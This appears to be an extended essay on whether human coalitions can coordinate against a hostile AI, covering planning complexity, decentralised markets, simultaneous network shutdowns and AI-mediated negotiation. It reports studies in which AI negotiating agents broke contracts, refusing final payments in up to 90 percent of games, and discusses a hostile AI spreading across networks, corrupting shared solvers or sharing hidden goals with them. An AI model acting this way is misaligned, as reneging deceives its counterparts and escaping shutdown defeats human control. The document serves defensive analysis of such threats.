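These experiments show that several AI agents can be much less efficient than one agent doing the same job because they have to coordinate. None of them compared AI teams with human teams, so they can't show whether a hundred states would lose more efficiency. Human coalitions are almost certainly slower than AI teams. Even if a team of agents needs 44 turns instead of 7 and each turn takes ten seconds, it finishes in under eight minutes, while governments may need days to arrange their first meeting.

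## When many separate decision-makers compute better than one

In an economy, millions of people make most of their decisions separately, and food still reaches the shops. If separate decisions can handle a task of that size, the second premise of the argument from hardness is wrong to assume that having more decision-makers always adds to the computational burden.

In the 1930s, economists debated whether a socialist state could allocate resources efficiently. They recognised that the information needed is dispersed throughout the economy, according to Mookherjee (2006, *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*). Oskar Lange proposed that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply. Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which ship has room for more cargo, and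 that nobody could pass it all to a central office. Prices let people act on such knowledge without passing it on. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and a cannery uses less of it without having to know why. Lange replied in an essay published in 1967 that a computer could now do the market's work by solving the equations in less than a second.

### The size of a central plan

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long it would take to compute a plan for an economy. He assumed the economy was linear, meaning that the 20,000th towel takes exactly as much cotton and labour as the first. For the best methods he knew of, the guaranteed running time grows roughly as n³·⁵, where n is the number of quantities the planner has to choose, so making the problem a thousand times as large multiplies that time by about 30 billion.

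The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million quantities in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the planner has to treat the same product in different places as different products. With a thousand places, there are 12 billion quantities, and even under that assumption a single plan takes about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher plan saves very little time. Computing only the prices and letting people trade doesn't help either, because nobody knows a faster way to find the prices than to find the plan.

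Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song improved the theory in 2019 by proving that the running time need only grow as about n²·³⁷. At that rate, computing the same plan would take about five months, although their method is mainly of theoretical interest.

Planning a defence against an AI would also be a much smaller problem than planning the Soviet economy. Choosing how much of each of 60 countermeasures to use on each of 200,000 networks involves 12 million quantities, which a desktop computer could handle if the problem were linear. It probably wouldn't be linear, because many of the choices are all or nothing. Shalizi gives the example of a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which has a fixed minimum cost however little the plane carries. No general method solves problems with such fixed costs quickly.

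The planner also needs accurate facts, and people lied to Soviet planners about what factories could do. Hayek's objection therefore applies to a defence of any size, while Shalizi's calculation matters mainly for very large plans. A hostile AI would have the same trouble getting accurate facts about networks it can't see into.

### Trading without a planner

Axtell (2005), in *The Complexity of Exchange*, argues that real markets can't work the way economists often describe them, as if an auctioneer set all the prices before anybody traded. In that description, the auctioneer announces prices, everybody reports what they would buy and sell, and the auctioneer changes the prices until supply equals demand for every good. Axtell's objection is that this computation can take more than polynomial time when people's preferences are not as simple as in Shalizi's linear economy.

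In Axtell's alternative, people meet in small temporary groups and trade whenever they can all gain, with many groups trading at once. An earlier version of the paper, Axtell (1999), proved that trade in pairs reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Reaching it takes a number of trades proportional to A × N², for A people and N goods. Doubling the number of people doubles the number of trades but also doubles the number of pairs who can trade at the same time, so the process need not take longer.

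Suppose A has a generator that is worth nothing to A, 6 to B and 10 to C. Any two people who trade split the gain equally. If A meets B first, A sells the generator for 3, and B then sells it to C for 8. A gains 3, B gains 5 and C gains 2. If A meets C first, A sells it for 5, so A and C gain 5 each and B gains nothing. C ends up with the generator either way, and no further trade can help anyone.

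The example also has the drawbacks that Axtell describes. The same generator can sell for 3, 5 or 8, and who gets richer depends on the order of the meetings. Neither outcome is in the core. When A meets B first, A and C gain 5 between them, although they could have secured 10 by dealing directly. When A meets C first, A and B gain 5 between them, although they could have secured 6. Neither pair can make the better deal afterwards because A has already sold the generator, but states that did badly might refuse to trade the next time.

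Ghosal and Porter (2010), in *Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics with Decentralized Exchange*, object that Axtell assumes groups know enough to calculate their best trade directly and doesn't explain how the right people find each other. In Ghosal and Porter's model, people meet in random pairs, make random offers that would benefit themselves, and reject any offer that would leave them worse off. This process still converges to an outcome that no pair can improve on, which is also Pareto-optimal under some further conditions. In simulations with a common type of preference, it converged quickly.

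Trade in pairs can still miss gains that need three people. If A wants what B has, B wants what C has, and C wants what A has, no two of them can make a trade that benefits both. Ghosal and Porter found that some experimentation can overcome this.

In Axtell's result, the traders have an easier goal than the auctioneer, since any Pareto-optimal outcome will do. A single computer that knew what everybody had and wanted could simulate all their trades one after another in polynomial time, so the result does not mean that many minds can solve problems that are too hard for one. Stodder argues in *Complexity Measures and Macroeconomic Stability of Centralized and Decentralized Exchange* that centralised exchange has a far lower worst-case complexity than decentralised exchange with money, and may reach an efficient outcome faster as long as the centre can keep up with the computation. The traders'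 advantage is that each already has the information they need.

### When prices don't settle

Markets can also take exponentially long to get close to balance when prices adjust by themselves. In 2010, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis studied rules that change prices based on past prices and past gaps between supply and demand. They proved that for every such rule, there are markets it can't bring close to balance in a polynomial number of steps.

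*Effective Price Mechanisms* (Simon and Saari, 1978) showed that a rule that always eventually finds the right prices has to take account of how demand for each good responds to the price of every good, including its own. With 100 goods, there are 10,000 such responses, and the rule can't manage with much less information.

Prices settle more easily when goods can replace one another, as batteries and generators can. Cole, Fleischer and Rastogi (2010) proved that prices in some markets converge quickly even if each one changes at its own pace and in response to local information only. But when people need goods in fixed proportions, such as one pump for every generator, the fastest known methods for finding prices that balance the market take exponential time, according to *Can Markets Compute Equilibria?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. Some defensive measures, such as closing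 a data centre and closing its backup, depend on each other in the same way.

The limits on communication also apply to markets. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2005) proves that its result on dividing items between two parties, such as the two agencies with 100 specialist teams, also covers procedures that use prices.

These are worst-case results, and simulations can look much better. In *The Complexity of Coordination*, simple agents interacting over a network with a few highly connected members reached an equilibrium in reasonable time. But *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no process meeting a few minimal conditions leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

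### Comparing markets with central control

Moyaux and McBurney (2008), in *Centralized vs. Market-based and Decentralized Decision-Making*, reviewed studies from economics and computer science. They found that markets and central control were equally efficient on average, but market results varied more. They suggest this may be why organisations keep switching between centralised and decentralised structures.

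In one study, a computer for each office in a Xerox building in California bid for cold air. This auction kept temperatures closer to their targets than conventional controllers did. Fredrik Ygge and Hans Akkermans later used simulations to find out why. Each conventional controller had measured only its own room, while the auction combined information from every room. When conventional controllers were given information about the whole building, they did about ten times better than the auction. The auction had originally done better because it shared information, which a central system can also do.

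Another study simulated a supply chain with one agent in charge of production and another in charge of transport:

| Who plans | Cost with good forecasts | Cost with poor forecasts | Seconds to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent follows simple rules | 22.7 | 23.4 | 0.03 |
| Each agent optimises its own part | 21.7 | 22.7 | 0.07 |
| A central program optimises everything | 20.7 | 25.3 | 0.22 |
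| The agents adjust a central plan | 20.2 | 21.4 | 0.44 |

The central program did better than the separate agents when it had good forecasts and worse when it had poor ones. Letting the agents adjust a central plan was cheapest in both cases but took the longest to compute. The study used only two agents, so it can't show what would happen with a hundred.

### Local knowledge or speed

Bolton and Farrell (1990), in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay*, compare letting people decide for themselves with directing them centrally. When people decide for themselves, those with low costs can step forward without being asked, but two people may do the same job, or everybody may wait for somebody else. They conclude that decentralisation is better unless the problem is urgent and private information matters little.

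Suppose either of two teams could clean a hospital's network. Each team's cost is equally likely to be 2 or 8, and only that team knows which. If a coordinator orders team A to start immediately, the average cost is 5.

If the teams decide for themselves, a team with a cost of 2 starts immediately, and a team with a cost of 8 waits a day to see whether the other starts. If neither does, A starts. There are three possibilities:

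- Both teams have a low cost, with probability 1/4. They both start, for a total cost of 4.
- Only one team has a low cost, with probability 1/2. It does the job alone for 2.
- Both teams have a high cost, with probability 1/4. A does the job for 8, but the hospital waits a day.

The average harm is 4 units, plus a quarter of the harm from a day's delay. Letting the teams decide is therefore better if a day's delay does less than 4 units of harm.

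If the possible costs are 4 and 6 instead, private information matters less. The teams' average cost is 5.5 even if delay does no harm, which is worse than the coordinator's 5. But if there is no hurry, the teams can take turns deciding to avoid duplication, which lowers their average cost to 4.5.

Bolton and Farrell also found that these coordination problems disappear as the number of participants grows without limit, if the distribution of costs is common knowledge. Suppose there are 1,000 identical jobs and 10,000 teams, and each team volunteers if its cost is in the lowest tenth of that distribution. About 1,000 teams will volunteer, and the number will rarely be off by more than 60, or 6 percent. With 10 jobs and 100 teams, the number will often be off by 3 or more, which is at least 30 percent. For work like this, having more deciders makes coordination easier, contrary to the second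 premise. But nobody may know the distribution in the first days of a new kind of attack.

### Which defensive tasks can be divided

Whether a group can do without a joint plan depends on how its members' efforts combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished cases where the result depends on the total effort, the best effort or the worst effort. Here is what a hundred operators could expect if they succeed or fail independently:

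| Task | What counts | Chance that each operator succeeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching systems | The total | 95% | 95 networks patched on average |
| Trying different countermeasures | The best | 2% | 87% chance that at least one works |
| Shutting down every network at once | The worst | 95% | 0.6% chance that all of them do |

Patching a network and watching it for intruders both depend on local knowledge that its operators have, such as which old program will stop working after an update and what normal traffic looks like. Operators of different networks can do both without waiting for one another, just as organisations divide work into units that rarely interact. An operator who makes a mistake mostly harms their own network.

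Varied countermeasures also need little planning. Once one operator finds something that works, the others only have to hear about it and copy it. But the 87 percent in the table depends on the operators trying different things. If they all buy the same product, their chance of success stays at 2 percent.

None of these advantages apply to a simultaneous shutdown. It is urgent, and local knowledge matters less because the AI can survive on any network that stays up. One holdout spoils the result, as one low choice did in the minimum-effort experiments. By Bolton and Farrell's test, this is a task for central direction. Operators can still prepare separately, for example by testing their backup systems and deciding which services they must keep running by other means, leaving only the switch-off time for the joint plan.

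The same action can fall into either group, depending on its goal. If the defenders want to slow the AI down, each patched network helps. If they want to remove it completely, patching can fail the way a shutdown can, because one neglected network may be enough for the AI to return.

The AI can also divide its work among copies that look for weaknesses in a hundred networks at the same time, and one success may be all it needs. Tasks that can be divided therefore don't necessarily favour humans, but they reduce the disadvantage of having many separate decision-makers. A hundred operators who each decide for themselves are also harder to predict, because the AI can't learn what they all intend to do by obtaining a single joint plan.

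## Aligned AI as a solver of coordination problems

A hundred operators who need central direction could get some of it from an AI they trusted. Negotiators tried something similar in the 1970s with a much simpler program.

### A computer model at the Law of the Sea talks

From 1973 to 1982, a United Nations conference negotiated rules for the oceans, including the deep seabed. Companies hoped to mine metal-rich lumps of rock there, and states had to agree on what the companies would pay an international authority. A group at MIT led by J. D. Nyhart built a financial simulation of a seabed mine, and MIT Sea Grant (1978) described the simulation for business readers.

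*Getting to Yes*, by Roger Fisher and William Ury, describes a negotiation over mining fees. India proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted none. A model indicated that a fee due five years before a mine earned anything would make mining almost impossible, so India's representative agreed to reconsider. The model also indicated that companies could afford some initial fee, and the United States changed its position too.

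Such a model can also help the parties find a deal that suits both. Suppose a company has to earn 15 percent a year on its money, while the authority could borrow at 5 percent. For the company, paying $60 million now is as bad as paying about $121 million in five years. The authority would accept about $77 million in five years in place of $60 million now. If they agree on $100 million in five years, both do better than with the immediate fee.

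*The computer as mediator* (James Sebenius, 1981) examines four negotiations in which people used models. When a model seems independent and credible, negotiators can learn from it, find joint gains, and give up a position without conceding to an opponent. But Sebenius warns that models may be irrelevant when the parties' basic values clash.

The publisher's description of his later book, *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, calls the resulting financial agreement remarkably sophisticated and the American rejection of the treaty abrupt. *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons* (Bräuninger and König, 2000) reports that Britain, Italy and West Germany also rejected the seabed rules. Bräuninger and König try to explain this by what states wanted from the authority's decision-making rules, which a model of mining profits couldn't settle. In 1994, states dropped most of the detailed payment terms.

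### Six steps to an agreement

The economist Ronald Coase argued that parties with clear rights can reach an efficient outcome by bargaining if bargaining takes no time or money. In 2025, Peyman Shahidi and four colleagues asked whether AI agents might bring about a "Coasean singularity". *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea as a dramatic fall in the time and money needed to make deals, which would let self-interested agents reach highly efficient agreements tailored to their needs.

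How much this would help a human coalition depends on what makes each step of an agreement difficult:

| Step | Main obstacles |
|---|---|
| Finding out what each party wants | Communication and incentives |
| Searching for a package | Computation |
| Explaining the package | Communication |
| Spotting likely defectors | Computation and incentives |
| Writing commitments | Incentives |
| Checking compliance | Communication and incentives |

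### Finding out what each party wants

An AI could interview a hundred operators at once, each in their own language, and summarise their needs within an hour. This would remove much of the communication needed if those needs fit on a few pages. But if the values operators place on different plans follow no pattern, Nisan and Segal's limit on communication applies to AI delegates too. Even if each delegate had complete information about its own operator, the delegates would still have to exchange an impossible number of messages.

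Delegates may also misunderstand the people they represent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Annie Liang in which an AI copy of each person searches for a partner among endless other copies. If enough characteristics matter, even small errors in the copies make this search worse than meeting just two candidates in person. Similarly, if a state has fifty requirements and its delegate independently gets each one right with probability 0.98, the delegate has only a 36 percent chance of getting them all right.

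Some parties will also lie. An operator who would lose 10 from a shutdown might claim to lose 30 to get more compensation. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this kind of incentive limits what any bargaining rules can achieve. In Radner's example, two divisions bargain over parts, and the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both sides take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises them, no rules can capture more than about 84 percent of the possible gains on average.

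A mediator can't raise that figure by computing more. It could do better if it could check the parties' claims, for example by inspecting both sides' accounts and revealing only whether a trade is worthwhile. Each party would then have to open its records to a mediator that its rival also uses.

### Searching for a package

Computers have already found good plans for kidney exchanges and for assigning television channels, even though those problems are computationally hard. An AI could make such methods available to coalitions that don't have years to hire specialists, by turning the members' descriptions of their needs into a problem that existing software can solve.

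A bargaining game shows how much of the difficulty of coordinating comes from missing information. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which three players trade coloured chips that are worth different amounts to each of them. No player knows the others' values. On each of nine turns, one player proposes a swap, and the other two accept or decline. In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups of people achieved 53.7 percent of the largest possible total gain. AI agents playing one another achieved 59.5 percent. A linear program given everyone's values can calculate the maximum, so the best trades are easy to find once that information is in one place.

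Current language models also struggle when a plan has to cope with uncertainty. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) had AI agents negotiate 11-week catering contracts. In the harder versions, ingredient prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. The agents were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, in all nine pairings of customer and supplier.

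The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Their contracts were fairly efficient without uncertainty, but in one highly uncertain version, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better. The agents rarely specified what should happen if something went wrong, unless their instructions encouraged it.

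A coalition might therefore do best to use language models to talk to its members and conventional software to search for the plan. A shutdown plan would need to provide for many failures, such as a hospital losing its backup power.

### Explaining the package

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported results from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It helps small groups find common ground on political questions:

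1. Each person writes down an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated vote picks one.
4. The group criticises the winner, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The statements took account of minority views as well as the majority's. This is good evidence that AI can help with communication in a negotiation, but the participants only had to endorse a text and didn't have to give anything up if the group agreed.

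Researchers have since tested AI help in games where people earn money from their deals. Zhu and colleagues had 243 people play the chip game in 81 groups of three. Each group played once with each kind of help:

- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move, and the player could not change it.

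Players could decide on each turn whether to use the AI. All three kinds of help used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Kind of help | Change in the group's share of possible gains | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19% |

The remaining 21 percent wanted no AI. Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29 percent of the time, and when they changed the trade's size, they usually made it smaller. Only 30.5 percent of players changed their proposals after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their first decision 96 percent of the time.

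Zhu and colleagues conclude that people filter out much of the benefit of AI advice, but the gain from delegates is uncertain. The gain's p-value is 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help, so the evidence against chance is weak. The comparison group also came from the earlier experiment. A gain of 8.4 points would put groups with delegates at about 62 percent, above the 59.5 percent that AI agents achieved without people, so luck may explain part of the gain.

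The players had some reason to ignore the AI's advice. Nobody had told them that the AI was good at the game, and waiting for its advice used up more than ten seconds of a 60-second turn. A minister with days to decide and evidence of the AI's past performance might listen more, but would have to answer for a decision that nobody in the government can explain.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the AI acts unless the user vetoes its move in time. A coalition could similarly agree that a shutdown plan takes effect at noon unless a member objects by eleven. This would save time when members are slow to reply, but not when they disagree.

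### Spotting likely defectors

An AI could look for groups that would gain by leaving an agreement and suggest changes to the terms before anyone signs. It could check all the small groups quickly, though not every large one. It would still need to know what each member wants, and a member planning to defect has good reason to hide that.

Sajja and Zimmermann's results suggest a simpler check. An AI could look through a draft contract for points where a party has already received most of its benefits but still has most of its costs to come. They gave the three models contracts to carry out with partners who kept their side of the deal. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the customer, broke the contract in 90 percent of games, typically by refusing to make the final payment after all the food had arrived. In one game, Claude Opus 5 supplied food until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost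 of ingredients, then stopped.

Changing the schedule of a deal can sometimes remove the temptation to break it. A customer who pays 30 after receiving everything can gain 30 by refusing to pay, while one who pays 1 after each of thirty deliveries can never gain more than 1. People rarely divide deals this finely because each payment takes effort, but AI agents could handle thirty payments as easily as one. A simultaneous shutdown is harder to divide, since an operator who goes first may lose customers before anyone else acts.

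A list of likely defectors would also be useful to the enemy. A hostile AI that obtained it would know whom to bribe first.

### Writing commitments

Wyse and colleagues tested whether AI agents cooperate better if they can write contracts. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a board of red and blue squares. Each player had two green chips for the neutral squares, but otherwise one had only red chips to pay with and the other only blue. They could promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract they could break those promises. Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, broke 32 percent of their promises on average.

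In one version, the players agreed in advance who would pay for which squares, and a program then made the payments automatically. A player who couldn't pay scored zero for the game. This raised their total score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, the results depended heavily on the form of the contract:

| Form of contract | Games in which both players finished |
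|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Ordinary language, interpreted by another AI | 46% |
| Terms enforced by a program | 79% |

The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the others. But players who had one were more likely to think they needed no further trades, even when the contract didn't cover enough squares for them to finish. A coalition could make the same mistake if its members stopped negotiating once they had signed an incomplete plan.

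The program worked because it controlled the chips. A program can hold an operator's deposit and pay it to the other members if the operator fails to shut down its network, but it can't shut down the network unless the operator has given it control of the equipment. An operator might reasonably refuse, because a hostile AI that got into the program could then switch off hospitals and power stations.

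AI agents may also be able to make commitments that people can't. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Moshe Tennenholtz on players who submit programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two players would both gain from cooperating, but each would gain more by cheating. Both could submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is an exact copy of itself and cheats otherwise. If either player submits a different program, the other player's program cheats, so neither gains by switching. States could use such programs to make decisions about money or computer access, but a government could still overrule its program when the time came to act.

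Without such enforcement, a delegate that is loyal to its own side may be a bad partner for everyone else. Sajja and Zimmermann told their models only to maximise their own payoffs. The three models broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. When the models were also told not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the range fell to 2.8 to 13.1 percent. Their payoffs fell too, so a state might be tempted to leave these instructions out.

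### Checking compliance

Some promises are easy to monitor. Anyone on the internet can check whether a public website has gone offline, and an AI could check millions. It is much harder to find out whether an operator has left a private connection open or kept a few machines running on a separate network. AI could help inspectors read the operator's records, but the operator would first have to provide complete ones.

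Monitoring also helps only if somebody acts on what it reveals. When partners broke their contracts first, Sajja and Zimmermann's models broke theirs in return in at least 89.5 percent of the relevant games. This response protects a buyer from paying for food that never arrives. In a shutdown, it would mean reconnecting a network because another operator had failed to disconnect, which could let the AI spread further.

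### When breaking the deal pays

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a case where even free and instant bargaining fails. Firms can save money by replacing workers with AI, but laid-off workers buy less from all the firms.

Suppose ten firms can each save 7 by automating, and each firm that automates reduces the industry's sales by 10, or 1 per firm. A firm that automates gains 7 − 1 = 6, whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each saves 7 and loses 10, so each is worse off by 3. An AI mediator could immediately tell them that nobody should automate. Every firm could agree not to automate and still gain 6 by breaking the agreement.

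A partial agreement doesn't solve the problem either. If six of the ten firms act together to maximise their joint profit, they take account of only 60 percent of the sales that their automation destroys. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't see how much their rivals have automated, and that automation is hard to reverse once paid for. Giving every worker an AI agent to bargain with their employer would not help enough, because much of the harm falls on other firms.

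The proposed solution is a tax equal to the harm each firm does to the others, which is 9 in the example. A firm that automated would then lose 3. A government can collect this tax and demand the records it needs, but a coalition of states has no government above it.

How much an AI could help depends on the assumed payoffs. If a shutdown needs every operator, the operators mainly need confidence that the others will take part, which an AI could help build by showing them who is ready. If the shutdown can succeed without some of them, each operator is still tempted to stay connected and leave the shutdown to the others.

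### Sending an AI to the table

A state that sends an AI to negotiate may get worse terms because of how people treat AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri studied this in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), with 2,234 people in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as a human or an AI, but every player was human, and players didn't know their own label.

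| In groups with both labels | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Share of rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18 percent less. Most of the gap came from worse terms and the rest from exclusion. The gap was nearly twice as large in groups with two "humans" as in groups with two "AIs", and there was little sign that it changed over the ten rounds.

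Some groups learned that the AI players were acting for a human, and others that the AI players were acting independently. The gap was £0.148 in the first case and £0.160 in the second. Chance could easily produce this difference, although the experiment couldn't quite rule out a small benefit from acting for a human.

Since all the players were human, the experiment measures the effect of the AI label, not how well an AI would bargain. A very good AI negotiator might gain more through skill than it loses because of the label. However, Zhu and colleagues hid the use of AI from the other players, so the gains in their experiment might have been smaller if those players had known. The disadvantage should shrink if every state uses a delegate. Players in groups where all three had the AI label earned only about 5 percent less than players in groups where nobody had it.

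If every state uses a delegate, each has a reason to choose a stubborn one. If two states are dividing 100 and one sends a delegate that will refuse anything below 60, a flexible opponent may accept 40. But if both send delegates like this, they can't reach a deal. States have always been able to send tough negotiators, but Hadfield and Koh point out that it is easier to choose an AI's preferences than a person's. They warn of a race to the bottom that could destroy the gains from bargaining.

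### One solver for every side

A single mediator that everybody trusts would avoid the contest between delegates, but rivals may not agree on who should build and run it. A model works best in negotiations when all the parties accept it, understand roughly how it works and have helped to develop it. Meeting these conditions takes time, and a large AI system is much harder to understand than a spreadsheet of mining costs.

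Members don't have to trust a solver completely if they can check its answers. It may be hard to find a shutdown plan that meets every member's conditions, but each member can quickly check whether a proposed plan meets its own. Members can also compare the plan with those from other solvers. But a dishonest solver could still choose whichever acceptable plan most favours its owner, and members may have no quick way to check a claim that no group would gain by leaving.

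A flaw in a shared model can mislead everyone who relies on it. The International Seabed Authority (2022), which regulates deep-sea mining, describes a newer MIT model that its secretariat commissioned to help states discuss payments. Southern Fried Science's *Updated financial model for deep sea mining makes more sense fewer dollars* reports that some of the model's prices were puzzling, particularly for manganese, and that the negotiations depend on knowing what the minerals are worth.

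Small errors in such a model can have large effects. Suppose a mine has costs of 80 and true revenue of 100, so its profit is 20. If the model puts revenue at 120, it forecasts a profit of 40, twice the real figure. An authority that set a fixed payment at half the forecast profit would take the entire real profit. An adversary could cause an error like this by changing one price, without deceiving each negotiator separately.

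Using several solvers helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a coalition follows the majority of three solvers, and the enemy has a 10 percent chance of corrupting each one. If the corruptions are independent, the enemy has a 2.8 percent chance of controlling the majority. If all three are copies of the same model with the same weakness, that chance may be close to 10 percent. Hadfield and Koh make a related point about markets, where independent mistakes by AI buyers can cancel out, but not if the buyers share a bias or a third party manipulates them.

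The danger is greatest if the solver and the hostile AI come from the same developer. They might share hidden goals or a training flaw. Even an honest solver might have weaknesses that the hostile AI could identify from its own design. A solver can also pass every test and fail only against such an opponent, so a good record in ordinary negotiations is limited evidence that a coalition can rely on it.

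The defenders may lose their aligned AI just when they need it, because it probably runs in the kind of data centre they plan to close. They would have to finish the plan and distribute it before the shutdown, or keep a copy of the AI on machines isolated from the hostile one.

### How much of the gap could close

Suppose a coalition needs ten days to agree on a shutdown. It spends five days collecting information, two days comparing and drafting plans, and three days waiting for governments to decide whether they trust the plan and one another. If an AI cuts the first seven days to an hour, the coalition finishes in just over three days, about 3.3 times as fast. A much faster AI could save only part of that hour.

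The evidence is strongest for the claim that AI could help coalitions search for plans and handle messages faster. A coalition whose members share a goal and can exchange everything they know would then face much the same planning problem as a single planner, but it would still need enough computing power and a connection that the enemy couldn't cut.

AI would probably help least with incentives and trust. It can suggest payments, deposits and schedules that make defection less attractive, but somebody still has to provide the money and accept the enforcement. The three days of waiting are also easier to shorten before a crisis than during one. Beforehand, governments could use AI to draft and rehearse a plan, test the solver against people trying to corrupt it, and decide what evidence would be enough for them to act.
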